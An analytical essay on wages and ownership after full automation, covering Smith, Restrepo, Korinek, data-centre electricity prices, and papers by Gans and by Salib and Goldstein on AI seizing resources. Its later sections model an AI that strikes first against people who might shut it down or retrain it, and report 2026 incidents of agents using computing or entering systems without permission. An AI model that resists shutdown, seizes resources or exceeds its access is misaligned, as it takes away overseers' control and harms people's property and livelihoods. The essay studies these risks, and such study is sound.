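In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. In Smith's main example, an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing power could instead produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patients.

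The argument works as long as computing power stays expensive. By Smith's figures, a human appointment is worth a fifth of an AI one, so the most a human doctor can charge is a fifth of what the AI's computing power costs, and never more than 200 dollars:

| Price of the computing power for one AI appointment | Most a human doctor can charge |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 |
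| $10 | $2 |

If suppliers can provide that much computing power for 10 dollars, they will keep adding more until the same amount again would do only 10 dollars' worth of engineering, which puts the doctor in the bottom row.

Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, richer people spend more, and their spending raises the value of AI's best uses, so using AI for anything else always means giving up something valuable. That is true, but the price of computing power depends on its least valuable use, not its most valuable one. Drinking water, for example, is worth more to people than almost anything else, but it is cheap where suppliers can easily provide more.

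Smith also accepts that the argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Energy is not such a limit, because people need it too. Smith proposes the difficulty of making chips, citing as evidence Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. However, wages depend on the cost of a calculation rather than a factory, and that has kept falling even as factories became more expensive.

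Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, two years later. In a new preface, he says the danger is instead that AI might take so much land and energy that too little remains for people. He now describes the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres. Such a limit would turn machines into something like a fixed factor. If a unit of computing power cost 10 dollars to supply and the limit kept its price at 2,000 dollars, doctors would keep their 200 dollars, patients would go without the better appointments, and data-centre owners would collect 1,990 dollars of rent on each unit. A government could take most of that rent by auctioning the permits.

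So the disagreement is mainly about whether the supply of machines will stay limited. Binder estimated how fast that supply could grow using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The estimate assumes that AI and robots can do all human work, but it assumes no other new technology. In a fully automated economy that builds its own workers, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months.

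Binder expects the first years to be different because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. That would raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factories. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Smith could therefore be right about wages while machines are scarce, and Barnett could be right about the period after that.

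Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Early on, AI workers might multiply faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they need. Later, land and other things that investment can't supply would be scarce. In the small economy, where land is fixed, multiplying both workers and machines by ten lowers the wage by about a fifth, and multiplying them by a thousand halves it. Doubling productivity would offset even the thousandfold increase, so Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years. But productivity can't grow for ever. At 1 per cent a year, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

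This may be too optimistic about the early years. Higher productivity also makes building more machines profitable, so it supports wages only until builders catch up.

Barnett expects that in the very long run, AI's energy needs will set the lowest possible wage. Suppose a machine can do an hour of human work with 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity and has almost no other costs. Someone who works eight hours a day then earns at most enough to buy 8 kilowatt-hours a day. The average person today uses about 60 a day, counting all forms of energy. Higher electricity prices would not help, because they would raise the wage and the cost of living together.

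### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, also assumes that computers can eventually do all work, but finds that total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. If there is only bottleneck work, output becomes

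Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone who works, and A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. Each worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace them. Some supplementary work may stay in human hands, but it pays even less than this, since otherwise firms would automate it.

With A = 1 and 100 workers who would each take 1 unit of computing power to replace, the economy develops like this:

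| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stop growing but don't fall, and nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. At the lower figure, 8 billion brains perform about 8 × 10^25. If computing power grew ten-million-fold, to 10^28, the labour share could be at most about 0.8 per cent.

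Korinek's economy has the same wage ceiling as Restrepo's model, but land is scarce, so a machine's earnings fall until they just cover its upkeep, and human wages fall with them. In Restrepo's model, a unit of computing power always earns A, however many units there are, because nothing else runs short.

Restrepo's proof that total wages don't fall relies on the fact that a representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If the market paid them less than that, the economy could increase its output by sending them there, which is impossible if it already uses its workers efficiently. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production also requires something finite, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Suppose the zone makes 100 units of output on 10 plots of land. At a rent of 1 unit per plot,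 its workers keep 90 units. If AI firms bid the rent up to 5 units, the workers keep 50, and at 10 they keep nothing.

Even then, Restrepo argues, wages and rents combined would rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. In the small economy, too, the owners of land and older machines gained more from AI workers than human workers lost. People who own an average share of the land would therefore gain overall, but those who own none would lose wages without gaining any rent.

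Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* is gloomier. According to its abstract, quoted on Marginal Revolution, wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines become able to do everything people can. This is easier to reconcile with Restrepo's result than it looks, because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. Workers who can still do something machines can't may earn far more than they would in that economy, and Restrepo also finds that their pay drops suddenly when AI masters the last of their tasks.

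### What happened to horses

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 250,000 to 4.7 million. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but farmers still replaced them because a tractor did more work for each dollar of upkeep.

The number of horses fell by an average of about 5 per cent a year. If a farm horse works for about 15 years, owners could have achieved most of that decline by not breeding replacements. Smith points out that calories were getting cheaper, and that the scarce resources were land for city stables and the time people spent looking after the animals, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. Tractors therefore did not starve horses by outbidding them for food.

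Horses also owned nothing and could not vote, whereas 26 million people in their position could have voted to tax tractors. So although the history of horses is a good warning about wages, it is a poor guide to whether people would survive low ones. Smith expects governments to intervene before AI takes the energy people need to live. Binder is less confident that voters will keep their influence, because a government with automated industry and weapons would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

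### What data centres have done to electricity prices

Homes and data centres buy power from the same grids, so electricity is a good place to look for early signs of people being outbid. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, with support from Google's charitable arm. They report that residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly matching it from 2019 to 2024. They attribute the rise to a mix of causes that differs by region, including work to strengthen grids, repairs after storms and wildfires, fuel prices and growing demand.

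The clearest evidence that data centres raise prices comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), from the independent body that watches PJM's markets, breaks down what wholesale power cost in the first half of each year:

| Dollars per megawatt-hour | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
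| Energy | 49.21 | 72.68 | +23.47 |
| Capacity | 6.39 | 19.61 | +13.22 |
| Transmission | 18.82 | 19.88 | +1.06 |
| Other | 1.73 | 2.32 | +0.59 |
| Total | 76.16 | 114.50 | +38.34 |

Capacity payments go to power plants for being available when demand peaks, and PJM sets them by auction. The monitor calculated what these payments would have been without demand from data centres, and found that data centres added $11.11 to the 2026 total. That accounts for most of the rise in capacity costs but less than a third of the increase in the total.

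The estimate leaves out any effect on energy and transmission prices, as the trade publication Utility Dive (2026) notes, so the true effect is probably larger. But data centres are unlikely to explain most of the jump in energy costs. They use power at a nearly constant rate, but energy cost 155 dollars in January and 40 in March, so winter weather and fuel are more likely causes.

Much of the capacity cost is for data centres that do not exist yet, because PJM holds its auctions in advance, using forecasts of demand. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed 6.5 billion of the 16.4 billion dollars in costs to data centres, including about 6.2 billion to data centres that had not been built, according to Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, data centres account for 29.4 billion dollars, or 46 per cent of the total. If companies cancel some of those projects, customers will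 have paid higher prices because of demand that did not materialise.

The extra money households pay for electricity goes to the owners of power plants. People also own the data centres, so the higher bills result from competition between people. They show that demand from AI owners can make a necessity more expensive for households, but not whether autonomous AI, spending its own earnings, would take an ever larger share.

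Over a longer period, however, data centres seem to have lowered electricity prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 3.5 per cent between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund.

Simply comparing states would be misleading, because companies may choose to build where they expect cheap power. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues use the US government's 1947 map of planned interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and attract data centres. The researchers argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, the plan is connected with today's electricity prices only through data centres. The map predicts the location of data centres only moderately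 well, which makes the result less certain. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimated effect is about half as large.

Electricity prices can fall when demand grows, because much of a bill pays for wires and plants that cost the same however much power people use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of 1 billion dollars, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours and spends 5 cents on fuel for each, so it must charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centres then buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. The price falls to 14.2 cents if serving them adds 100 million dollars to fixed costs, but rises to 15.8 cents if it adds 300 million.

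Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) and Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) both find that growing demand has historically coincided with lower prices, and both point to PJM as a sign that this may be changing. The evidence from PJM is therefore consistent with the evidence from the states, because new demand lowers bills when a grid has spare capacity or can expand cheaply, and raises them when it can't.

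### How fast supply can respond

PJM's supply is not keeping up with demand. Utility Dive reports that PJM's auctions fell short of the target for reserve capacity by about 210 megawatts for 2026/27 and by about 6,520 for the following year. PJM expects peak summer demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. The report also finds that obstacles outside the market are slowing new construction. Watten and colleagues mention a backlog of orders for gas turbines, a shortage of transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal permits.

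Peak demand in that forecast grows by about 4 per cent a year. Doubling generation in four years, as in Binder's scenario, would require growth of 19 per cent a year. Binder assumes tireless robot builders, but they would still have to wait for permits. While the power supply grows this slowly, it will limit the number of AI workers, which helps wages, but it will also raise household bills.

How much bills rise depends on what utilities build and where. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data-centre projects running, a total of 38.9 gigawatts. Without new plants or lines, unmet demand would equal at least 9.5 per cent of the electricity supplied. With the cheapest combination of new plants and lines, households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour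 in summer, or about 16 dollars a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 per cent of the increase, and charges for new transmission account for the rest.

If developers could also build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents. The 1.64-cent estimate is based on 2023 weather, and using the weather from other recent years gives between 1.28 and 2.26 cents. Companies may never build some of the announced projects, so the simulation is better at comparing policies than at predicting bills.

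How the costs are divided among customers is also a choice. In the same simulation, the increase for households grows to 1.87 cents if data centres are assigned no share of transmission costs. Monitoring Analytics would instead make data centres in PJM buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that other customers no longer pay for it.

### Memory chips, land and water

The same competition occurs in the market for memory chips, where prices are not regulated. Manufacturers can use much of the same equipment to make memory for laptops or for AI servers. In December 2025 the American chipmaker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, citing the surge in demand from AI data centres. Manufacturers can make more memory, unlike land, so high prices should eventually increase supply, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

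Land with a good connection to the grid is often scarce. Zhou and colleagues modelled adding 5 gigawatts of demand at each of six places in Texas without building anything new. The grid failed to deliver at most 140 gigawatt-hours over the season around Houston and Austin, but 18,700 at Childress, in north-west Texas. Data centre operators therefore have reason to bid for well-connected sites, which are often close to cities where people also want to live. Owners of these sites will gain, but people who rent nearby may pay more.

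Long before AI, people lost necessities to other people who could pay more for them, so this can happen without machines owning anything. Smith notes that agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that cash crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

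## Whether ownership and taxes would hold against more capable AI

Once wages no longer cover people's needs, people live on what they own or on what a government collects for them. Each of the rival positions assumes that some such right to property or taxes can be enforced. Machines can remain property only if their owners can switch them off. Korinek's landowners must be able to collect their rent, and the AI in Korinek and Lockwood's tax model pays its taxes in full every year. If these rights can be enforced, governments can correct most of what goes wrong in the other models. Otherwise, machines can take land and energy without outbidding anyone.

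Korinek and Stiglitz think ownership could survive a modest gap in intelligence. The people who enforce property rights have not always been the cleverest, and they could threaten to turn off the computers that a somewhat smarter AI runs on. If the gap grew too wide, people might be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. (Two-year-olds do inherit houses, but only because other adults protect the inheritance.)

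### An economy where the strong take from the weak

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans replaces the market with a "jungle" in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and weaker agents cannot combine their strength. If an AI is stronger than every person and always gains from having more, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything.

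An AI with limited wants would stop earlier. For example, one that could make paperclips only from metal would leave farmland alone. But it would have a reason to research how to make them from other materials.

Gans then lets the AI start with no strength and pay to become stronger. Suppose people own 100 units, spread evenly across all levels of strength, so that an AI with strength y can take 100y. The AI gains from more strength until the next step costs more than it brings in:

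| Cost of strength y | Strength chosen | Taken from people | Spent on strength | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40y² | 1.0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 100y² | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 250y² | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

Anything that makes people harder to rob, such as better computer security, protects their property even if the AI's goals stay the same. The AI can only use resources it has already taken for each new step, so it needs a first victim it can rob with almost no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI starting with persuasion or trade.

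### Why an AI might not create a stronger one

Gans argues that an AI might choose not to become strong even if it could. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AI systems, and that gaining power requires a system that specialises in doing so.

Suppose a paperclip AI has obtained 5 units of resources by trade. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that system will become stronger than its creator and use everything it can take to grow stronger still. The paperclip AI would lose all 5 units, so it leaves the other system off. It has the same problem controlling AI that people have. It would still create AI systems for research, because they could not take anything from it.

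The paperclip AI might try to design a power-seeking AI that hands over its gains and then shuts down. Gans doubts this would work, because the new AI could never be certain that its job was done. Since shutting down is irreversible, it would keep gathering power in case it was still needed.

Gans concludes that AI systems would get resources only through voluntary trade, and that rules against AI owning property might be self-enforcing, because property rights would protect AI systems from one another.

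The argument has a large gap, which Gans acknowledges. An AI that could improve itself while keeping its original goals would have no reason to hold back. Developers also tend to build general-purpose systems, which can acquire the skills needed to gain power along with their other skills. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that its developer, Anthropic, judged it too dangerous to release publicly. People might also switch on a power-seeking AI, for example as a weapon.

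Gans's claim that voluntary trade with AI can't make people worse off is too strong in any case. In the earlier example, machines ruined a landless person simply by paying landowners more rent.

### A game in which each side gains by striking first

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, look for a reason why a capable AI would respect people's property. They treat people and AI as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI attacks by permanently removing people's power to interfere.

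Today's law encourages people to attack. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the owner may delete it at any time. The payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

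Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side does not. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment changes nothing, because it already expects deletion. A peace treaty would not help either, since no court could enforce it after one side had won.

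Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. People could then, for example, trade computing power to an AI for a vaccine, and courts could enforce these bargains because each would be small. In their model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trade permanently. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, so peace is worth more than a surprise attack.

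Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that economic ties reduce conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But a very advanced AI might be able to do without people more easily than either side in these cases could have done without the other.

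The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally raise the number of trades needed, but impatience can also make peace impossible. With a discount factor of 0.96, a gain repeated every year forever is worth 25 times its yearly amount. Trade must therefore bring the AI more than 200 a year, or 67 trades, to be worth more than 5,000. At 150 a year, trade never becomes worth that much, however long it lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 50 a year. Patience therefore makes the AI more peaceful in this model, although it also helps an AI outbid people for land.

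Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side may strike because it fears that the other will. The fear that is enough to cause an attack depends on the total value of future trade:

| Value of all future trade to each side | Chance of being attacked at which striking first pays |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Peace would be extremely fragile just past 1,667 trades. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still easily refuse to, to show that they intend to cooperate.

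### Whether trade would go on paying

Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution fails if AI no longer has a use for human work. The two sides could still trade land and other resources, but only until the AI had bought everything it wanted. After that, peace would depend on people's comparative advantage. As in Smith's argument about jobs, that advantage helps people only if AI is short of something people don't need, such as chips. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

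Comparative advantage protects people only weakly, because an AI gains less from each trade with them as machines get cheaper. Land and energy may also become more valuable, which would make their owners richer but give the AI more to gain by seizing them.

Trade could break down long before it stopped being useful. Suppose it brings each side 300 a year, and both know that it will become worthless in year 20, when both will attack and each get 1,000. In year 19, trading is worth 1,260, which is 300 plus the present value of next year's 1,000. A surprise attack is worth 5,000, so both attack in year 19. The same reasoning then applies to year 18 and to every year before it. Salib and Goldstein's result therefore requires that nobody knows when trade will end.

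Enforcing ownership and taxes also requires courts and police that can act against both humans and AI systems. Courts could fine an AI of roughly human ability, and owning property would give it something to lose. Arbel and colleagues rely on the same incentive for companies run by AI. But fines would not restrain an AI that could defeat the police, and Salib and Goldstein agree that granting or refusing it rights would make no difference. To stop AI systems from becoming that capable, Salib and Goldstein would deny them any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also consider forbidding AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence.

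Salib and Goldstein's plan to let AI own property, so that it has a stake in peace, conflicts with the proposal to protect people by keeping AI from acquiring land. In Korinek's model, people disappear if AI gradually buys up the factor in fixed supply, such as land. A compromise would let AI own money and computing power but not land or energy sources, though an AI short of energy would have the strongest reason to reject it.

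### How much people could keep

Salib and Goldstein also consider how two sides might divide resources to avoid a war. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of everything and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. The AI would then accept any division that gives it more than 40 per cent, so people could keep up to 60. The same calculation shows what happens as the AI becomes stronger, if it cares only about how much it can expect to get:

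| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AI's expected share from war | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 99% | 50% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

In the fourth row, the AI would gain by fighting if the law gave people half of everything. A claim is more likely to last if the AI would lose less by honouring it than by going to war. The 0.01 per cent that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for people would meet this condition in every row.

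Weinzierl doubted that an AI would allow the tax in Korinek and Lockwood's model, and the tax is a bigger burden than its annual rate suggests. With the model's logarithmic preferences and a discount factor of 0.96, paying 4 per cent of its capital every year for ever is as bad for the AI as losing 62 per cent of its capital once. An AI certain to win would therefore fight unless the war destroyed at least that share of its capital. A tax of 1 per cent would be equivalent to a single loss of 21 per cent, so a lower tax would be easier to defend.

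With these preferences, spending nothing is infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of losing everything would deter the AI. Real systems may be less cautious, but Salib and Goldstein argue that an off switch that works only some of the time still makes an attack less attractive.

They also suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI seized control. This would harm AI far more than people, who can do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The last row of the table shows how much such a threat could help. But the system might go off by mistake, and a hostile AI would try to disable it before attacking.

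### States that no longer need their citizens

People could lose their property and benefits even if AI never attacks them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. The need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. If AI does all this work, governments lose a reason to respond to their citizens, and protesters lose much of their power.

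Suppose a government raises 40 units of revenue a year, of which workers pay 30. A general strike could cost it three-quarters of its revenue. After automation, it raises 60 units, of which workers pay 1, and it gives people 40 units in benefits. Without these people, it would lose 1 unit of revenue and save 40 in benefits, leaving it 39 units a year better off.

Every plan to support people through taxes faces a serious problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution makes up for people's lost economic power by making them depend on the state, just as the state stops depending on them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend part of their gains on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. None of this requires an AI that seeks power. Countries and companies that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't.

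People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to get necessities or lose basic freedoms.

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on jobs and services for citizens. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens have material security but little say in government.

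Norway was a democracy long before it discovered oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This supports Irwin and colleagues' advice to pass taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still taxes workers and relies on human police and soldiers.

Pensioners also give reason to doubt the argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies pay them large sums because they vote. But they also have working children, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them. After full automation, no worker would have such an interest in protecting people who live on benefits.

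*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Voters who noticed the loss early might slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition between countries puts any country that slows down at a disadvantage, and that the companies with most to lose would use their wealth to oppose a slowdown. People could therefore avoid the gradual route in principle, but they would have to act while governments still needed them.

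### How weaker owners have fared

Corporations are the best evidence that law can govern powerful non-human owners. They hold property, pay taxes and usually obey court orders, although many are richer than the people who sue them. They also lobby for rules that favor them, and multinationals move profits to countries with low taxes. But corporations act through human managers and staff, whom courts can imprison and who may refuse to break the law, and an AI that ran its own affairs would not depend on such people.

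Owners with little power can keep their rights when others gain from dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who can't vote, and that few governments tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless. Seizing these groups' property would drive away future business.

That reason was not enough in Portugal, where the Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent. It took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover loans from someone in prison. The country lost, but the Inquisition gained, and the king could do little to stop it. Salib and Goldstein's game leaves out this danger by treating each side as a single player. One AI system or one company might likewise gain from an attack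 that harmed all the others.

The United States guaranteed land to Native Americans by treaty, then broke many of those treaties when settlers wanted the land. Korinek and Stiglitz's "reservation" for people would similarly depend on a stronger party keeping its promise.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents used computing resources or entered computer systems without permission while pursuing their tasks. These agents did not reliably respect ownership when it got in their way. However, people could still stop them, so the incidents are only weak evidence about what AI would do if nobody could stop it.
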